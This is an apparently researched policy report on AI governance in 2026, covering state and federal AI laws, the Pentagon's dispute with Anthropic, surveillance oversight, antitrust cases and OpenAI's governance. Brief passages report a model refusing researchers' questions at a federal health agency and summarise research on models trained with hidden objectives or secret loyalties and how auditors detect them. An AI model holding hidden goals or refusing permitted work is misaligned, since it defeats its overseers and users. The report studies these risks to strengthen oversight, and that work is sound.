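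No court had settled that question by late November, but the pressure may already have weakened one state's law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker version that mainly requires companies to notify people. The lawsuits were not the only cause, since Colorado's politicians already had doubts about the original law and had postponed it.

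In Utah, Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, and a House committee passed it without opposition. The White House then wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable." The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the proposal back.

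Congress has meanwhile moved towards a compromise. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. Obernolte and Trahan's narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

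On 19 November, after her party won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep more protective rules. The revised version would also require audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

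National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* concludes that the elections made Congress much less likely to cancel state AI laws. But Democrats still lack the votes to pass their own. They have about 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 usually needed, and they don't have the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. Schruers expects some federal movement, while neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expects a comprehensive law within a year.

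The president also keeps the tools he created without Congress, including the executive order, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) explains. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that in October the Justice Department merged its AI task force into a new, larger one, which took over its staff and open cases. The states can therefore keep making rules for now, but they may have to defend them in court.

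The industry argues that one national rule would be cheaper and clearer than separate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA's Schruers gives the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. Small businesses find such conflicts hardest to handle, and some may withdraw from a state rather than try to comply.

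The CCIA also estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, an estimate that depends on the group's assumptions that state laws slow AI adoption and that faster adoption would raise productivity.

The argument about conflicting rules is convincing for laws that reach thousands of ordinary businesses, but much weaker for laws on frontier developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only a handful of very rich companies, and the two laws are similar enough that one safety plan could largely satisfy both. A national rule with weaker duties would save these companies little money but remove much of the oversight they now face.

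A federal minimum that states could exceed would address more of the industry's objection without that loss. Companies would have a common standard, although they would still have to follow stricter rules in some states. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective, and companies would probably fight over that in court. The main advantage is that a future Congress or president could not remove every safeguard by weakening the federal one.

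### Do rules protect the biggest companies?

Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones, so a rule meant to restrain them may also protect them from competition. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) measures this effect for the GDPR by tracking the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained most.

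Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The law also seems to have discouraged newcomers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have collected data that users would not have wanted to share.

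The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, even a dentist's office, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most of their duties. A company that can pay to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can also afford to write a safety plan, so compliance costs under these state laws are unlikely to protect the leading AI companies much from competition. The EU's threshold for operations is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so it is more likely to burden a smaller challenger. Requiring a licence to train models would be riskier still, because established companies could lobby the licensing office to keep rivals out.

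Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more serious danger. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. More recent research has found milder forms. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) shows that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Staff at a frontier AI regulator would face the same temptation, since the companies they oversee can pay the best technical staff many times their government salary.

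Influence can also weaken a law before it passes. New York's legislature voted to forbid companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. The companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

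State regulators depend on local industries too. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state supervisors, who were required to take turns examining the same American banks. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often, and lenient states had more bank failures. The paper attributes the difference mainly to state officials' concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. It found no evidence that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

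California has an especially strong reason to be lenient with AI companies. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), an August report found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, although he could still settle on easy terms.

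The bank study does not mean that Washington would be tougher on AI. Federal bank supervisors had strong legal powers and experienced staff, whereas the federal body that tests AI models has been renamed twice since it began as the AI Safety Institute. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how changes in the body's leadership and staff have affected its independence. The present administration also opposes binding safety rules. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the president's veto as a reason for Congress to pass only light rules.

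Barnett lists AI companies' political influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. He considers this influence reversible, but the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to undo. Political influence is easier to reverse when companies have to win over several regulators instead of one. Illinois can require audits when California does not, and an attorney general can sue when a federal agency will not. Butler's proposal that Congress match the strongest state protections would keep more than one regulator in place, provided the federal law also lets state attorneys general enforce it.

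## How can governments be stopped from using AI to escape their own checks?

Several regulators are harder for an AI company to win over than one, but they all belong to governments that use AI themselves. Officials need limits too, because a government that can use AI for policing, war and administration needs fewer people willing to obey it. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people and ran roughly 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Even so, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces did not shoot. Software can already do part of the informants' work by sorting messages and matching faces.

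Elected governments could also gain a great deal of power without breaking any law. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. For example, tax offices don't check every return in detail, and cities don't pursue every breach of their building rules. With cheap AI labour, officials could find a violation by almost anyone and then prosecute only their opponents. Limits on government power that worked when people enforced the law may therefore be too loose when AI does.

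### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about such limits. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed some work that Anthropic forbids ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the defence department (which the administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

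In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

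Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

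At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still e-mailing Amodei draft contract language and calling the two sides "very close".

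The department had used two supply chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage military systems | "Any person" who might do so |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the exclusion in place |
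| Final ruling | 27 August: measures unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Permanently blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic | Lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts |

In the California case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the department could choose any supplier, but that punishing Anthropic for its criticism violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

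The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the broader law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. It accepted the department's concern that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation, whatever its maker's motives. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent.

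The evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The appeals court gave the government much more benefit of the doubt, partly because the country was at war.

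On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

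For now the department can keep Claude out of its contracts. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it also raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier might not have been able to afford the refusal or the lawsuits.

### A check on the state, or private power over it?

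Anthropic's supporters can argue that it acted as a conscientious official would, declining to take part in two activities that threaten citizens' freedom while leaving the government free to use other suppliers. "All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. In 2023 the US intelligence agencies acknowledged in a report that they buy commercial data that can reveal sensitive details about almost anyone. AI could combine these purchases into a file on every citizen, and much of that might be legal.

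The opposing argument is that voters elected the president but not Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said its executives had expected the department to phone them for permission if it needed an exception. Anthropic can also change its mind, as it did when it dropped its pledge to pause development. If the public accepts a company's right to refuse surveillance work, it may have to accept another company's right to refuse work on an antitrust case or taxing the rich.

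Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on how many suppliers there are. While the government can choose among suppliers, one company's refusal doesn't take the decision away from voters, but it also achieves little, because another company will probably agree. If every supplier refused, refusing would work, but a handful of executives would be setting military policy. Anthropic's refusal is most useful as a warning of a gap in the law, which Congress could close by writing both prohibitions into statute.

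A government department that dislikes a company's terms can stop buying from it. It doesn't need to retaliate by forbidding unrelated businesses from dealing with the company, and threatening to do so discourages other suppliers from asking for any limits. In Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic makes a similar argument about the exclusion that the appeals court upheld, although the court found that a contract term, not the company's opinions, prompted the decision.

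### Rules for the government's own AI

Beyond contract terms, Forethought suggests that government AI should never serve a political party's interests, and that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to a large group of autonomous weapons might need approval from several officials, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Forethought also raises the idea of a ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home, and an off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

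Only a legislature can impose such rules on a head of government, and current law covers little of this. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of federal troops as police, but the Insurrection Act lets the president make exceptions. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A statute with precise prohibitions would be harder to undo than a directive, though a legislature loyal to the head of government could still repeal it.

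Governments have often divided armed force to prevent coups, setting up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command so that rebellious officers would have to fight another force. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied this practice, called counterbalancing, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). Using data on security forces in 110 countries, she found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed in countries with such forces.

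Counterbalancing also has risks. Creating a new force made a coup attempt more likely in the following year, apparently because officers resented losing resources and status, and an attempt that meets armed resistance can turn into a civil war. Counterbalancing also protects dictators as well as democratic leaders, since the extra force usually answers to the ruler. Forethought's version would therefore have to divide control among people the head of state cannot easily replace. Dividing control would be safest before anyone holds unified command of autonomous weapons, because nobody would lose power in the change.

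### Suppliers, refusals and audits

Buying military AI from several companies is meant to limit the damage if one company has built a secret loyalty into its systems. A defence ministry can adopt this rule itself, or a legislature can make it a condition of funding. Forethought adds that having several weapons manufacturers would not help if they all used one company's AI to design and pilot their products. The Pentagon gave similar agreements to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, but the dispute has shown how quickly it can drop a supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many others that had never raised such concerns. If all the remaining suppliers accept any lawful use, having several protects against a disloyal company but not against a government that wants to abuse its power.

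Training models to refuse would protect against abuse by officials, if the refusals held. Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to break the law, evade security controls or insert secret loyalties. Developers can adopt such refusals on their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude already includes a refusal to help with illegitimate seizures of power, but it covers only the company's general-access models. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, has a monitoring system that cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it.

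Refusals are also hard to design because planning a coup may look like ordinary legal or political work in any one conversation, and a model may not know whose account of the law is correct when officials disagree. Forethought therefore recommends logging how people use the most powerful systems, so that reviewers can spot a pattern across many sessions.

A government can get around a model's refusals by retraining the model, if it has the access to do so, or by buying a more obedient one. The Washington ruling adds a third way, which is to exclude the supplier. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company cannot alter the model after delivery. A model that reliably refuses unlawful orders also constrains operations.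 National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Unless the full court or Congress narrows the ruling, a company could lose its defence contracts for building in the refusals that Forethought recommends.

Auditors checking a model for secret loyalties should be able to examine its internal workings, training data and training code, with a record of who changed what, because talking to the finished model is not enough. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only query the model. A determined chief executive would presumably hide a loyalty more carefully than researchers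 running an exercise to learn from it.

No government has to commission such audits of the AI it buys, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware. If they are right, the Pentagon cannot rule out hidden loyalties in the models of more cooperative suppliers either. An executive could undo an audit requirement by restricting auditors' access or firing them. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. A judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

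### Equal tools for legislatures and courts

A legislature whose staff read documents without AI cannot keep up with ministries that use thousands of AI agents. Forethought therefore wants governments and developers to share AI for strategy and analysis with all political parties, courts and auditors, while restricting AI for weapons design to a few closely supervised bodies. Most legislatures could buy the strategy and analysis tools from their own budgets without anyone's permission.

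In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's purchasing, to supply Claude Gov to Congress and the courts as well as the executive. After Trump's order in February, the GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for federal agencies. Congress and the courts would be safer with their own contracts, because the GSA answers to the president.

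Legislators also need information to analyse. According to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*, Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to coordinate their responses with it. A law could require AI suppliers to send usage records directly to committees, with members from every major party receiving the same copy. Otherwise, even with very good software, legislators could analyse only what the president chose to show them.

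### What surveillance reforms achieved

Governments have not yet tried most of these safeguards, but the United States has spent fifty years trying to control secret surveillance. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of telegrams from cable companies, and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, set up a secret court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents in the United States.

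Critics call the surveillance court a rubber stamp because it usually hears only the government's side. The Wall Street Journal counted 11 rejections among more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, but this count leaves out applications that were changed. In 2013 the court's presiding judge reported that about 24% of applications over three months had changed substantially after the court reviewed them. More worryingly, President George W. Bush authorised wiretaps without the court's approval after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When the New York Times revealed this in 2005, Congress responded with a 2008 law that legalised much of the programme and protected the telephone companies from lawsuits.

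The court had also secretly allowed the NSA to collect records of almost every American phone call. The public learned of this in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. An independent federal board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection, left the records with phone companies, and let the court hear outside lawyers on new legal questions.

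The new limits narrowed the programme less than their wording suggested. In 2017 the NSA had 40 targets but collected more than 534 million call records, because the law also covered people whom the targets' contacts had called. The agency shut the programme down by 2019 after technical problems, and the legal power to run it expired in 2020. In 2024 a proposal to require warrants for searching Americans' messages in a different NSA database failed in the House on a 212–212 vote. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the independent board, leaving it with too few members to function.

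The reforms were worth having because they ended some abuses, but the permanent overseers prompted none of the major changes. Journalists, and burglars who stole FBI files, exposed the abuses before the Church Committee met, and an insider exposed the phone records programme. AI could leave fewer insiders who might leak, so records that officials cannot delete and staff with legal protection would matter more for AI surveillance than they did for phone surveillance.

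Local governments have tried to control surveillance technology before the police buy it. More than 20 American cities and counties require their elected councils to approve it first, usually after a public hearing. San Francisco went further in 2019 and banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had done the same at least 13 times despite a similar ban. San Francisco's voters loosened the rules on other police technology in March 2024, and New Orleans partly reversed its facial recognition ban less than two years after adopting it.

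Such bans change police behaviour, since a force without one would make far more than a handful of searches over several years. They are weak when a neighbouring force can run the banned searches, or when crime becomes a larger political issue than privacy. A ban that also covers results from other agencies and private companies, with penalties for officers who ask for them, would close the first, more obvious gap.

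European courts have stopped some AI systems. In 2020 a Dutch court halted SyRI, software that combined government records to flag people who might commit welfare fraud, because citizens could not find out how it worked. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down rules that let police in two states analyse large databases automatically. The court treated the analysis itself as an intrusion, even when the police had collected the data legally. This principle is useful for limiting government AI because a government may already hold most of the data it needs. But court victories don't always last. In 2020 British judges ruled that one police force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and resumed using the technology. In 2024 British police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces.

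### Does overseeing AI companies strengthen the executive?

A sceptic could accept all this and still object to regulating AI companies. If officials are the greater danger, safety rules, inspections and licences would give them a way to reward loyal companies and punish independent ones. In the Anthropic dispute, for example, Hegseth threatened to use a law that Congress had passed for industrial emergencies to compel the company to supply Claude.

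However, the government did not need AI safety rules to pressure Anthropic. It used its purchasing power, a 2018 supply chain law and a social media post. Leaving AI companies unregulated would remove none of those tools, and the public and Congress would know less about the terms on which companies serve the government.

Some kinds of oversight are much easier for governments to abuse than others. A minister who can block a company from releasing a model can trade approval for favours. Requiring companies to publish their safety tests gives him much less to trade, especially if the same reports go to legislators, state regulators and independent auditors. Courts should be able to review any order to withdraw a model, and the body that issues the order should not be able to use the model itself.

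Nationalising AI development, or merging it into one government project, carries the greatest risk. Forethought argues that nobody outside a single project would have AI good enough to check its work, while the army and ministries would depend on it for everything. Some security experts favour such a project, partly because it might guard its models better than competing companies do. If a government creates one, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and several organisations to sell access to its models.

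These arrangements still rely on officials to obey courts and legislatures. The administration's response to Lin's March ruling is modestly encouraging. According to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, it removed the supply chain label covered by her order and cleared the way for federal staff to use Claude again.

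## Can competition law or a company's own structure prevent one group from holding control?

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic in 2026 because several other companies were willing to sell it AI. With only one supplier, it would have had to accept that company's terms or take control of it. Competition (antitrust) law is meant to preserve this kind of choice for buyers, but it doesn't determine who runs each company. OpenAI has set up a charity to restrain its own leaders, and Anthropic has set up an independent trust to do the same.

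### Where AI markets are concentrated

AI depends on a few suppliers at almost every stage. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together supply about 60% of the world's cloud computing. Three developers supply most of the AI models that businesses use, and Apple and Google control the phone software that many people use to reach an AI assistant.

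These companies also own parts of one another. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google almost 14%, according to Under30CEO's *Anthropic IPO Prices Above Range in a Record Offering*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A new developer would therefore probably have to rent its computers from a company that partly owns one of its rivals.

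Governments have four main tools against this concentration. They can block a merger or break up a company that is already too powerful. They can also force a company to give rivals access to something they need, such as data or patents. Finally, they can require a company to serve every customer on equal terms, as railways and electricity networks must.

A duty to serve would have helped Windsurf, a coding company that lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. But a strict version would also have forced Anthropic to supply the Pentagon without its two prohibitions. A better rule would let a supplier prohibit certain uses, as long as it prohibited them for every customer.

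### What the big cases achieved

| US case | Suit filed | Remedy or final ruling | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | 1911 | 4½ years | Split into 34 companies |
| Bell System patents | 1949 | 1956 | 7 years | Free licences to existing patents |
| AT&T | 1974 | 1982, in force 1984 | 7 years, plus 2 to carry out | Local telephone networks became seven separate companies |
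| Microsoft | 1998 | 2002 | 4½ years | Rules on conduct, after an appeals court overturned a breakup |
| Google, search | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years, before appeals | Must share data with rivals; keeps its Chrome browser |
| Meta | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years | The government lost |
| Google, advertising | 2023 | 2026 | 3½ years, before appeals | Must open its ad exchange to rivals; keeps it |

Splitting a monopoly does not necessarily create rivals. When Standard Oil was broken up, every shareholder, including John D. Rockefeller, received shares in all the new companies, which mostly kept to their own regions for years. Rockefeller became richer because the shares rose in value. Even before the ruling, Standard Oil's share of American refining had fallen from about 90% around 1880 to about 64%, as new oilfields attracted competitors.

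The 1956 settlement left the Bell telephone system intact but made it license 7,820 patents without charge, including those on the transistor. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares how often later patents cited these inventions with how often they cited similar ones from elsewhere. It estimates that other inventors built on Bell's patents about 17% more often in the first five years. The gain came mainly from young, small companies outside the telephone industry. The paper found no effect in telephone equipment, because Bell still bought from its own subsidiary and newcomers had nobody to sell to.

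Free patent licences would probably do less to help newcomers in AI, since the leading developers keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them. A newcomer who learned the methods would still need enormous amounts of computing, so access to computers and customers matters more than access to the methods.

The AT&T breakup dealt with that problem directly. AT&T had made it hard for rival long-distance companies to connect to its local networks, so the settlement took those networks away. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% in 1984 to under half by the late 1990s. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19%, with the increase coming from companies outside the old Bell System. After Congress loosened the rules in 1996, however, the regional companies created by the breakup began to buy one another, and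 in 2005 one of them bought AT&T.

### Google and the slowness of courts

Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised both the software that websites use to manage their ad space and the exchange where advertisers bid for it. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell the exchange. She refused, calling a breakup "neither realistic nor needed", according to The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*.

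She ordered Google to stop tying the two products together and to let rival systems receive the exchange's bids in real time. A monitor with access to Google's source code will check that the company complies. The government's own expert estimated that ending one of Google's pricing rules would cut the exchange's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. The order lasts six years instead of the 15 the government wanted, and Google plans to appeal, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

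Critics think the judge was too cautious. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, argues that this ruling and the earlier one on search change very little for Google's monopolies. The European Commission, which fined Google €2.95 billion for similar conduct, has said that only selling part of Google's services would fix the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

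Brinkema had practical reasons for not ordering a breakup. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports that she doubted there was a credible buyer. Appeals would almost certainly have delayed a sale for years, while rules on conduct could take effect within a year.

She also had a legal reason, which matters more for AI. The appeals court in the Microsoft case held that a breakup requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. The government could not meet that test because Google had grown partly through lawful means. An AI company that became dominant mainly by building better models would be even harder to break up, because American law allows a company to gain a monopoly that way.

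In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta let Google keep Chrome in September 2025 but banned exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google can still pay Apple and others to feature its search engine. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to end those payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), while Google wants the court to reverse the whole ruling. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Koenig, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, 2026). The suit began more than six years before that date, when ChatGPT did not yet exist.

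A slow case can also fail because the market has changed. The government sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 a judge ruled that the government had to show that Meta was currently a monopoly, and that the government had not done so because TikTok had grown.

AI companies change much faster than that. Investors valued Anthropic at $4.5 billion in 2023, the year the government filed its advertising suit against Google. By November 2026, two months after that case produced a remedy, the stock market valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion. Even if the government won a suit against an AI company, the industry might have changed greatly by the time the case ended.

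### Faster tools, and how companies avoid them

Blocking a merger is quicker because the deal usually cannot close while regulators object. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm, whose chip designs most phones use, for $40 billion. It dropped the deal 17 months later, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued and British and European regulators had raised objections. Arm still sells designs to Nvidia's competitors.

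AI companies have found ways to combine without formally merging. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a rival developer, and paid about $650 million, mainly for licences. Britain's competition regulator decided that the deal counted as a merger but did not threaten competition. In March 2025, after a 15-month inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, it concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control, so there was no merger to review.

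The FTC studied the investments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic, which it put at more than $20 billion by early 2025. Its staff warned that the deals could make it expensive for the AI developers to change cloud provider and could give the investors confidential information about them. The FTC did not sue over the deals. The Justice Department asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but withdrew the request in March 2025 after Anthropic objected that the sale would hurt its ability to compete.

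The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids long trials by setting duties in advance. Since March 2024, companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers" have had to follow rules such as letting users remove preinstalled apps and not favouring their own services in rankings. They face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, about a year after the duties began.

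The EU's Digital Markets Act lists search engines, app stores, cloud services and several other services, but not AI models. It can still affect AI through the services on the list. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, and in January 2026 it began to set out how Google must give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones as its own assistant has.

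Emergency orders are even faster. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would bar competing general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp while it continued investigating, only a month after it had widened its inquiry to cover those terms. Such orders and duties imposed in advance suit AI better than American lawsuits, which begin after the harm and require courts to guess what the market will look like years later.

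### OpenAI's charity and the attorneys general

Competition restrains a company from outside, but its leaders still decide what its models do. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and its founders expected the charity's board to restrain its leaders. OpenAI created a business arm in 2019, which the charity controlled. The board could dismiss the chief executive, investors' profits were capped, and the directors would decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

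OpenAI's board used its main power once, when it fired Altman in November 2023, but staff forced it to reverse the decision within days. Investors then reportedly objected to the charity's control, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. In December 2024, OpenAI announced plans to move control to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

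More than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene (Fortune). Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. Their letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that "building AGI is not its mission". By that reasoning, needing money to build AGI faster could not justify giving up the charity's control.

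On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said that the charity would stay in control after all. The letter's organisers replied that this "might be a step in the right direction", but the company had given too few details to judge (Not For Private Gain (2025)). Under Delaware's ordinary rules, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

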